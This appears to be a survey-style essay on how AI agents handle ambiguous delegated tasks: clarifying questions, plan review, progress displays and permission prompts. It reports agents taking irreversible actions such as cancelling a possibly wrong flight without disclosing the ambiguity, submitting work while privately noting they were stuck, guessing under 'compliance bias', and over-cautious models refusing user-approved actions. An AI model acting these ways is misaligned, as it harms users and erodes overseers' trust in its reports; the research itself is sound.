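These times are all invented, and some are oversimplified. The loss depends on the particular doubt as well as the length of the job. Changing the colour of the headings takes a minute at any stage, so the agent should treat that doubt as a chatbot would. The formula also assumes that the answer settles the doubt. If it does so only half the time, the threshold for the report doubles to about 1.7%. Separately, if an hour of the agent's work takes up only ten minutes of the manager's attention, the threshold measured in her time is 5%.

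A low threshold for asking also burdens the manager when a job raises many doubts. Suppose the report involves 30 points, each with a 1% chance of an hour-long mistake. Asking about all of them takes 15 minutes and saves 18 on average, but the manager would spend those 15 minutes on every report and would probably answer the thirtieth question with less care than the first. The agent can settle many of these doubts without taking the manager's time. For example, if last quarter's report is in the same folder, the agent can open it to see which months the company counts.

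### The rule in decision theory

Weighing the value of a question against the burden of asking it is an old idea. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit it to work including Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory and Eric Horvitz's 1999 *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. A mixed-initiative interface lets either the person or the software take the next step.

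Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a procedure for language models. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then calculates how good its best action would be, on average, if it acted now. For each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers, revises the probabilities for each one, and calculates how good its best action would be then. The average improvement over acting now is the question's value. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

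The threshold is the simplest case of this procedure. If there are two readings and the answer always settles which one is right, the value of the question is the expected loss it removes, which is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the loss it would cause.

The procedure weighs how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. A simpler agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below, say, 90% accounts only for ambiguity. Dong and colleagues tested the difference in flight recommendations, online shopping, and a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

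These tests suit the theory better than delegated work does. Each ends in a single choice, such as a flight or a purchase, so a misreading never spoils hours of later work. The researchers also set the penalty for each question in advance. The manager's agent would have to estimate how much a question would burden her, and that changes when she goes home.

### When nobody is there to answer

Suppose the manager starts the job before going to bed and looks at it again eight hours later. If the agent asks about the quarter at step 6 and waits, the question delays the report by eight hours to avoid losing one. Even an agent that was certain to guess wrong would save time by guessing. If each step takes a minute, the choices look like this when she returns:

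| What the agent did overnight | If its reading was right | If its reading was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at step 6 and waited | The report takes another 35 minutes | The report takes another 35 minutes |
| Built the report and left the email as a draft | She can send it at once | Rebuilding it takes about 35 minutes |
| Built the report and sent it | The job is done | Clients have the wrong figures |

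Leaving a draft is about as good as waiting if the agent was wrong, and much better if it was right. So the agent should continue with whatever it can undo and stop before sending the email. It could even build both versions of the report without taking any more of her time.

This works only if she notices a wrong reading in the morning. It helps to record the assumption, such as by naming the months at the top of the draft. She still has to check the draft, so asking her before she leaves is better when possible.

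But an agent often can't know what to ask until it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this using database tasks with necessary information removed. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the request. In the quarterly report example, the agent might find a file labelled "Q3, Aug–Oct" while reading the sales files in steps 1 to 5, so the manager would do well to stay for those five minutes to answer questions.

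An agent can save the user time by asking its questions together. If the user loses five minutes of concentration to each interruption and takes half a minute to answer each question, four questions take 22 minutes when asked separately and seven when asked together. The agent should still keep each question in the group distinct. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of tasks with missing information, found that the most common fault in agents' questions was poor quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one.

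Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent adjusts to how available the user is. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting in a live session to answer, or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The option to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. It seems worth stating in a request when the user will be back, though the "busy" user in this experiment was a simulation that answered at once.

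### How much asking helps

Agents can do much better on an incomplete request if they ask for the missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 descriptions of software bugs, which removed details such as error messages and code. Six models then tried to fix each bug using the full description, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full text.

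Asking questions improved success rates by up to 74% over working from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The models differed partly in how well they used the answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after getting the answer.

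Vijayvargiya and colleagues probably measured larger gains from asking questions than they would have with ordinary requests. They found that real incomplete bug reports keep more concrete detail than the ones they shortened themselves. They also had to require the models to ask questions, because the models seldom did so otherwise.

Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks and let agents choose whether to question a simulated user. Gulati and colleagues later used the same benchmarks for their timed-clarification experiment. The results below show the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

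| Benchmark | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success when unable to ask | Success when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
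| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

How often a model asks questions is a poor guide to how much they help. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked at least twice as many questions. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 gained a lot from asking, while the other two models barely asked.

Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than missing wording. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a phrase such as "the file" replaced a file's name, but they were more likely to notice the gap when the name was removed altogether. "Third quarter" resembles the vague case because the request appears complete.

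In all these studies, the simulated user knows the answer, gives it immediately, and never tires of questions. The studies can therefore measure the loss that a question prevents, but they provide little evidence about the downsides of asking.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models through 100 sessions of office tasks each. The agents could ask a simulated user for missing information, but nobody prompted them to.

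| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | None | Not reported here |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked broader ones, such as what format the user would like, and never asked more than once. It still succeeded more often, perhaps because it was better at the tasks.

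Gulati and colleagues conclude that both models ask about goals too late. But in their timed experiment, the steep early loss of value appeared in the short MCP-Atlas tasks, and timing made little measurable difference in office tasks like these.

The rates of asking also vary between studies. On office tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks and probably different instructions. The large gaps between their results suggest that a model's readiness to ask depends heavily on its setting, so users can learn little from a label such as "never asks".

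HiL-Bench tests more directly whether agents can recognise what they need to ask. Trinh and colleagues took 300 database and software tasks and put three to five gaps in each. In one database task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop must be. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it asked about.

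| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, able to ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, able to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

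The drop in success makes an agent's questioning look worse than it is, because the agent has to close every gap to pass. If it has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four only 14% of the time. With three attempts, it would do so at least once about 36% of the time, close to the rate Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

The benchmark also excludes tasks that agents can usually solve by guessing. That makes it a good test of whether they notice missing information, but it makes guessing look riskier than it is for most requests. Still, a model that asks about only 14% of the missing information it needs will often misunderstand people.

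The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but carried on. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The second kind of failure may be easier for the manager to fix, since an interface could turn that written doubt into a question.

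### Whether agents take more care with permanent actions

Under the asking rule, an agent should need less doubt to stop and ask before an irreversible action. Zhao and colleagues tested how agents behave before such actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search returns one reservation but a match count of two, and the cancellation tool includes a notice that the action is permanent. If the agent cancels the reservation it can see, it may cancel the wrong person's flight.

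They ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier models, five times each. On average, these models acted in 80% of runs when only one record matched and in 54% when the search count included a second that wasn't listed. When the search listed both records, the rate fell to 20%. So many of these agents went ahead despite the warning about permanence and clear evidence of a second reservation, but most stopped when they could see that reservation.

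The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were much more careful than the earlier ones. When the search reported a second match, they opened that record every time and never acted without asking. This result covers only one kind of ambiguity.

The three models' care depended on the tool hinting that there was another match. When the search returned only the first match and gave no such hint, they acted without asking in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there was only one match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in both cases, it must act without asking equally often in both. An agent working with the sales figures for the quarterly report can be in the same position.

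Only one of the study's tests varied whether an action could be undone. For 13 of the earlier models, Zhao and colleagues changed the tool's description to say that the user could reverse the action at any time, and they added a second tool for restoring the record. Some models that had held back before acted more often, four of them by 21 to 44 percentage points under one set of conditions. So at least some agents take more care when an action is permanent. The researchers didn't give this test to the three newest models.

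Being able to reverse a cancellation helps Sophia Silva only if someone learns of the mistake in time, and the agents often didn't mention that there was another match. Of the 12 models that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule than the asking threshold. However unlikely a mistake is, an agent may act on an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption holds, the user has confirmed it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. For permanent actions with the user present, the two rules usually agree because the threshold is already very low. They differ when nothing suggests a second matching record. If a wrong cancellation would waste ten hours and only one request in 5,000 involves two people with the same name, the agent can act without asking under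 the threshold but must ask every time under the stricter rule.

Changing the tool can avoid this choice. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the shop's usual search returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. The researchers then built a search that asked for a street address whenever two customers matched. When the user was truthful and knew the address, no agent changed the wrong account, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer. Most customers would never see the question, because the search asked it only when there was more than one match.

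### The incentive to guess

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents guess too often because the people who train and measure them reward guessing, an incentive they call "compliance bias". They say it begins in training, where human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks add to it when they score only the final result. AgentBench, for instance, checks whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that guesses a customer's number correctly scores as well as one that checked it. Companies then track task completion and the number of turns, and asking a question makes both look worse.

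If a right result earns one point, and a wrong result or an unanswered question earns nothing, an agent gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong result instead lost *w* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *w* ÷ (1 + *w*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Without a penalty, an agent that delivers the wrong quarterly report gets the same score as one that stops to ask a sensible question.

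It is harder to show that this scoring caused the behaviour. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian don't train a model under two scoring systems and compare the results, and some models already ask too much. In 24 of their scenarios, the user had clearly approved the action. With no special instruction to be cautious, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only seven of these actions, while Llama 3.1 8B carried out 22. They call both extremes compliance bias, even though excessive caution is the opposite of what the term suggests.

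Telling agents to be careful can make them ask far more needless questions. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian instructed GPT-4o to pause in risky situations, it went from completing 19 of the 24 approved actions to completing one, and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models improved under the same instruction, so its effect depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they told agents to ask the user when a description fitted several records. Agents acted despite a counted second record in 9% of cases, down from 54%, but 16 of the 36 earlier models also stopped acting in most cases where only one record matched, and only seven became more careful in the right cases.

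Needless questions can also harm the work itself. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that success at fixing software bugs often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The extra answers gave the agent irrelevant material to work through, and some questions were about details the user was unlikely to know. The researchers trained a small model to ask only relevant questions that a user could answer. Its questions helped an agent fix as many bugs as GPT-5's did, with an average of 3.0 questions per bug instead of 5.1.

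Training can also help agents notice when they need to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a real gap and took away a third as much for each irrelevant or repeated one. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, so it had probably learned something more general than what to ask about databases. The result is some indirect evidence for compliance bias, since changing the reward changed how the model asked.

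## Showing the user how the request was understood

An agent can also reduce the work wasted on a misreading without asking a question, by showing the user how it has understood the request. A chat reply does this as a side effect, for example when it names the months that a total covers. An agent that works for 40 steps has to show its understanding deliberately, and early enough for a correction to save work.

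Unlike asking, showing can reveal a misunderstanding that the agent doesn't suspect. An agent that has never considered fiscal quarters won't ask about them, but it can still write "July to September" where the manager will see it. The drawback is that she has to notice the error herself.

### What the user needs to know, and when

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding to agents and list twelve challenges. Three concern what the user has to convey to the agent (the goal, preferences, and feedback for next time), and four are general, such as choosing the right level of detail. The other five concern what the agent has to convey to the user.

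| When | What the user needs to know | In the quarterly-report job |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | What the agent can do | It can send email as well as draft it |
| Before an action | What it is about to do | It will add up sales from July to September |
| During the run | What it is doing now | It is drawing charts from those totals |
| During or after | What else it has changed | It renamed two of the sales files |
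| After the run | Whether it achieved the goal | The report covers July to September, and the clients have it |

Bansal and colleagues argue that a user who states a goal also needs a way to verify that the agent understood it. In one of their examples, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. Any of the five kinds of information could expose this misunderstanding, but only the first two could do so before the agent books anything.

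The list comes from the researchers' experience of building agents and from earlier literature, and many of its examples are hypothetical. It works as a checklist, but it doesn't show which kind of information helps users catch the most errors.

### Restatements and assumption lists

The earliest and shortest way to show an interpretation is to restate the request. A restatement helps only if the agent would have worded it differently under the other reading. "I'll prepare the third-quarter report and send it to your clients" is useless because it repeats the ambiguous phrase "third-quarter". "I'll add up sales from 1 July to 30 September" gives the dates the agent plans to use, so the user can spot the misreading.

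The manager can read such a line in a few seconds while the agent keeps working. If she has already left her desk, the line takes none of her time but doesn't help her. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only seeking approval for individual actions. It presents this as an idea for later studies to test.

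A list of assumptions covers more. For the quarterly report, it might state the months, the currency, whether the totals include returned goods, and which clients will receive the email. The manager learns about choices she never thought to mention, but she has more to read, and an important item such as the months may be fourteenth in a list of thirty. The agent could start with the assumptions that most of its work depends on and leave out minor ones such as the colour of the headings.

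An agent can list only the assumptions it identifies, and one that assumes quarters begin in January may not identify that as an assumption. A fixed set of fields would help. If every report job had to begin by listing its period, currency, data source and recipients, the user would see which months the report covers even if the agent had not flagged them as uncertain.

### Plan approval

With plan approval, the agent writes out its whole plan and waits for the user to accept it before acting. Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code because users sometimes tune out repeated permission prompts during tasks with dozens of actions. In this mode, the user can edit or approve the plan and can still step in during the run. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where it finds that users most want to exercise judgment, but it gives no figures for that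 finding.

Showing the user a plan can reveal a misreading that approving single steps would miss, because a misread request usually affects the whole approach while each step looks sensible. A manager asked to approve "open the July sales file" has no reason to object, since the report could use July's sales in several ways. A plan that lists July, August and September but leaves out October lets the manager see if the agent has chosen the wrong months.

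Some developers use plans in this way. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asked an agent for a plan and no code because the request was fairly vague. The developer wanted to review the plan before the agent "does a ton of work" and spends tokens on it.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such system, in which a planning subagent can read the project but has no tools for changing it. The subagent writes the plan to a file, and the user either approves it or sends it back with comments. If the agent later finds something unexpected, such as a failed test that points to a deeper problem, it can have the subagent write a new plan. The user's approval of the first plan doesn't cover the second, so a misreading can enter here unless the user reviews the new plan too.

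Plan approval requires the user to take time to read the plan, and if she is away, the agent has to wait for her, as it would with a question.

### What a plan leaves out

A plan exposes a misreading only if it is detailed enough on the misread point. Suppose an agent intends to use the wrong months for a quarterly table, and the line in its plan is "Build the quarterly table". The manager approves it because she does want a quarterly table. The table below gives four ways this agent could write that line.

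| Line in the plan | What the manager can see |
|---|---|
| Build the quarterly table | Nothing about the months |
| Add up third-quarter sales by region | How the agent will group the sales, but not the months |
| Add up sales from July to September by region | The misreading |
| Sum column F of the files 07, 08 and 09 | The misreading, if she knows how the files are numbered |

The fourth line is more technical than the third but less useful to her, because she needs detail in terms she can compare with what she meant.

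Plans for coding agents often consist of details that may not show how the agent understood the request. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Of these, 54 listed implementation steps, 46 named files and locations, and 40 covered testing. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, so the proportions may reflect one team's habits. The study also left sections about the goal and scope out of this count, so many plans may have stated the goal. Still, a list of files to edit only shows the user where the agent will work, and that can be the same under different readings of the request.

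Whether a plan review catches a misreading depends on three things:

chance of catching it = chance the plan states the point × chance the user reads that line × chance the user recognises the error

If these chances are 50%, 60% and 90%, the review catches 27% of misreadings, or 54% if the plan always states the point. Suppose the agent misreads one request in ten, each misreading would waste an hour, and the manager takes two minutes to review a plan. On average, the review then saves her 1.6 minutes in the first case, which is less than it takes, and 3.2 minutes in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show that adding three words to a plan can make it worth her time to read.

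### How people review plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The study analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who used a GPT-3.5-based assistant for six everyday tasks, including currency exchange, a flight booking and a repair appointment. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, while others had to accept them. Separately, some could check and change each action as the assistant carried it out. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

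Participants trusted the flawed plans, which looked plausible, about as often as the correct ones. Among those who couldn't edit, the share who trusted a plan ranged from 79% to 97% for flawed plans and from 81% to 97% for correct ones.

Letting people edit the plans didn't fix this. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and on average the plans got slightly worse. In the currency task, the assistant had put two transactions into one step, although it could perform only one action per step. No one got the right outcome when they couldn't edit the plan, and 10% to 13% did when they could. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, but the success rate fell from around 92% to around 79% when people could edit it. Taking part in planning also increased participants' mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

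These results probably understate how well plan review would work for a misread request. Participants worked on assigned tasks for a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result, and at least one of the flaws broke a technical rule, learned from a short tutorial, about how the assistant executed steps. A manager who reads "July to September" in a plan for her own report knows what she meant and has more reason to care. But she would have to read that line attentively, and the near-identical levels of trust suggest that many people don't examine a plan that looks reasonable.

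In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, a smaller study that gave people more freedom, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for Microsoft Excel using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent first asked clarifying questions, then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, without low-level technical details. If a user skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan. Each of the 24 participants did one task with this mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a dataset.

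| Average per task | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements given unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Given in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Given after reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Given after seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Time taken | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Text generated by the model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

With planning, much of the conversation happened before the agent started, when a correction wastes no work. Most of this early conversation came from the questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and just two edited it directly. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without planning.

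The number of changes may be low because the plans were already right after so many questions. Kumar and colleagues also consider automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. The study can't show which explanation is right, because its tasks had no correct answer and misreadings therefore couldn't be measured.

Fourteen participants nevertheless praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan. An earlier study of data analysis, cited by Kumar and colleagues, similarly found that tools for steering an AI made people feel more in control but didn't improve their work. Kumar and colleagues see value in this feeling, and people who feel in control may well be more willing to delegate. But the feeling could also do harm if the manager thinks she has checked a plan when she has only glanced at it.

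Other designs let the plan be changed for longer. Kumar and colleagues describe Magentic-UI, which lets the user update the agent's proposed plan before the run, and Cocoa, which also lets the user and agent revise a shared plan partway through. Cocoa therefore gives the user another chance to notice an error after some of the work is done.

### Requirements the user does not know

The manager reviews a plan by comparing it with what she has in mind, so she won't notice that something is missing if she hasn't thought of it.

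*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, customers pay twice. If the agent had first presented a plan to "retry payments that time out", the owner would have approved it, because that was the request.

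The agent acts on what the owner meant, so this isn't strictly a misreading, but it limits what showing an interpretation can achieve, and it appears to be common. Liu and colleagues had annotators examine 100 coding sessions from *SWE-chat*. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project or from earlier results. The annotators knew how each session turned out, which may have made the missing requirements look easier to infer than they were.

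Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, to measure how well agents handle such requests. Each task has five requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the project's code or records, or by running experiments. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. GPT-5.6-Terra plays the project's owner, who knows only part of what the task requires. If the agent asks about anything else, the owner tells it to find out from the project.

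The agent can deliver its work up to four times, and a delivery succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. After a failed delivery, the owner describes one visible consequence, such as a customer who paid twice, and asks for a change. For comparison, the same models also receive the complete requirements at the start and have one attempt.

| Model | Success with complete instructions | With partial instructions, first delivery | After up to four deliveries |
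|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |

These eight frontier models lost 53 to 67 percentage points on the first delivery. (Four small models mostly failed even with complete instructions.) Part of the drop comes from the strict definition of success, since the losses were 23 to 43 points when measured by the share of requirements met. The tasks were also designed to leave out most of the requirements, so the size of the drop doesn't generalize to ordinary requests.

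Feedback helped, but after four deliveries the models were still 16 to 47 points short of their success with complete instructions. They fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next delivery and 15% in the one after that, but did not fix the other 40% in either. In most of the unfixed cases, the same model met the requirement when the instructions stated it, so the difficulty was in inferring the rule from the symptom. In one task, the owner complained about duplicate entries in a log of configuration changes. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the duplicates the owner had seen, but a second symptom of the same problem appeared in the next review. The model then delivered the same work twice more, unchanged.

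Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode with three of the models. The agent could read the project, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but couldn't edit anything until it had written a plan. First-delivery success stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote a plan that covered only part of the task.

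The test shows that writing a plan doesn't make an agent discover missing requirements. It doesn't show whether human review would help, since nobody reviewed these plans. But the owner in these tasks would have had trouble improving them, because the owner didn't know about the missing requirements either.

An agent can help by inspecting the project before it writes the plan and including what it finds. The plan for the checkout might read: "The logs show that most payments that timed out had gone through. I will check for an existing charge before retrying." The owner had never looked at the logs but can judge this easily, because they don't want to charge customers twice. In the quarterly-report job, an agent that reads the sales files first might write: "Your files label August to October as Q3, so I will use those months." This shows the manager that the agent has the right months,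 and it takes no longer to check than a plan with the wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that such inspection helps. When Liu and colleagues told agents to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to investigate the project, the share of requirements that frontier models met on the first delivery was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than when they followed the instructions literally. The literal version forbade agents to infer anything extra, so ordinary agents probably fall somewhere between the two.

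Investigation helped less in the research tasks than in the software tasks. A missing requirement in software often makes the program fail when the agent runs it, while in research the agent usually has to find it by reading the records. The quarterly report is more like the research tasks, since a total for the wrong months produces no error.

### An early sample of the result

A sample lets the user react to the work itself. After step 8, the agent could show the manager one finished chart with its months along the bottom. If the months are wrong, she has lost three steps of work. A sample can reveal problems that nobody would think to put in a plan, such as a chart that is too crowded to read. Samples suit people who work out what they want by seeing it. Kumar and colleagues say this is common among people who build spreadsheets.

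The user has to be there when the sample is ready, and a sample takes longer to judge than a line of text. It also has to include the doubtful point. If the agent does the layout first, the manager may approve a title page with no figures on it and learn nothing about the quarter. She would do better to ask for the part that most of the later work depends on.

Kumar and colleagues' planning mode included a button that produced a sample by running the plan only up to a chosen step, and six of the 24 participants used it. Kumar and colleagues point out that a half-finished spreadsheet often makes sense on its own, whereas a complex program may not run until all its parts exist. Visual Studio Code's *Get an agent back on track*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor, nevertheless advises programmers to review the first meaningful result instead of waiting for the whole task.

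### Progress displays

Some choices arise only after the run has started, so no plan can include them. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that is buying office supplies and finds that the cheapest shop can't deliver until next month. The user approved the plan to compare prices but has never considered the delay.

The travel task in the study by He and colleagues shows the same problem. The assistant made a correct plan, but while carrying it out often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. With nobody supervising the execution, 3% to 6% of the trips were correct, compared with 22% to 23% when participants could check and correct each action. This was the only one of the six tasks in which supervising the execution made a significant difference to the result.

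A progress display may not show how the agent understood the request. The spreadsheet agent that Kumar and colleagues built marks each step of its plan as pending, in progress or done, which helps the user decide when to come back. But a tick beside "Build the quarterly table" looks the same whichever months the agent used. Adding one line, such as "Using July to September for Q3", would expose the error if the user meant different months.

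Progress displays take up the user's attention throughout the run. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload had gone down. Frequent updates can also hide an important one. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a company's social media and reports every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of updates, the user misses the notice that a post will now appear during a sensitive industry event.

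They suggest that agents leave out detail about the steps the user expects and point out surprising ones. But an agent that has misread the request won't classify its own reading as surprising, so it may not report the choice of months at all. It would be safer for the agent to report every choice that much of its later work depends on, surprising or not.

### Steering and stopping

Once the manager spots the wrong months, she can correct the agent without waiting for it to finish. Visual Studio Code offers two ways to do this. If she steers, the agent finishes only its current action before reading her message. If she stops it, the program cancels the request and sends her message immediately. The guide recommends steering when the agent's current actions are safe but wrong, and stopping when it is about to do something destructive or affect an outside service.

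In steps 6 to 39 of the quarterly report, steering is enough, because one more chart in the manager's own folder does no harm. Steering becomes risky at step 40, when the agent sends the email. If the agent has already started sending it when the manager types her correction, it will finish before reading the correction. Stopping the agent might prevent this, but only if the email hasn't left yet.

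Steering takes less effort than starting again, but the manager has to work out what went wrong. The guide advises users to find the earliest point where the work diverged from what they wanted, and to avoid messages like "try again" or "fix it", because the agent can't tell from them what to change. She could write: "Q3 means August to October. Redo every total, chart and comment that uses the months, and keep the layout." This preserves the work that didn't depend on the quarter.

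Steering or stopping the agent does not undo what it has already completed. If the agent had also saved the wrong totals to a database that her colleagues use, those totals would still be there after it corrected the report.

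## Limiting the damage with approvals, checkpoints and undo

Asking questions and reviewing plans catches some misreadings, but an agent won't ask about an instruction it wrongly thinks it understands, and a manager may approve a plan she has only skimmed. Some misreadings will get through, so it also matters how much harm they can do before anyone notices. Different measures limit different parts of that harm.

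| Measure | What it reduces | In the quarterly-report job |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Irreversible harm | The agent stops before step 40, and the manager allows or refuses the email |
| Restricted access | Irreversible harm | The agent has no tool for sending email |
| Scheduled review | Detection delay | The manager looks at the draft after every ten steps |
| Checkpoint, draft or test copy | Discarded work and damage to existing files | The agent can go back to the state after step 5 |
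| Delayed sending | Irreversible harm, if someone notices in time | The email waits until the next morning |

Users can often choose how much freedom an agent has for each kind of action. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let an agent read her calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. Blocking an action takes none of her attention during the run, but she has to do that part of the job herself.

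### Why asking about every step fails

Prompting the manager before every step may protect the clients less than prompting her only before step 40. She would have to answer 39 harmless prompts first, and each one would give her another reason to expect that the answer is yes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands probably deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is stronger evidence that they read the prompts less carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

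To test attention directly, Anthropic then had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

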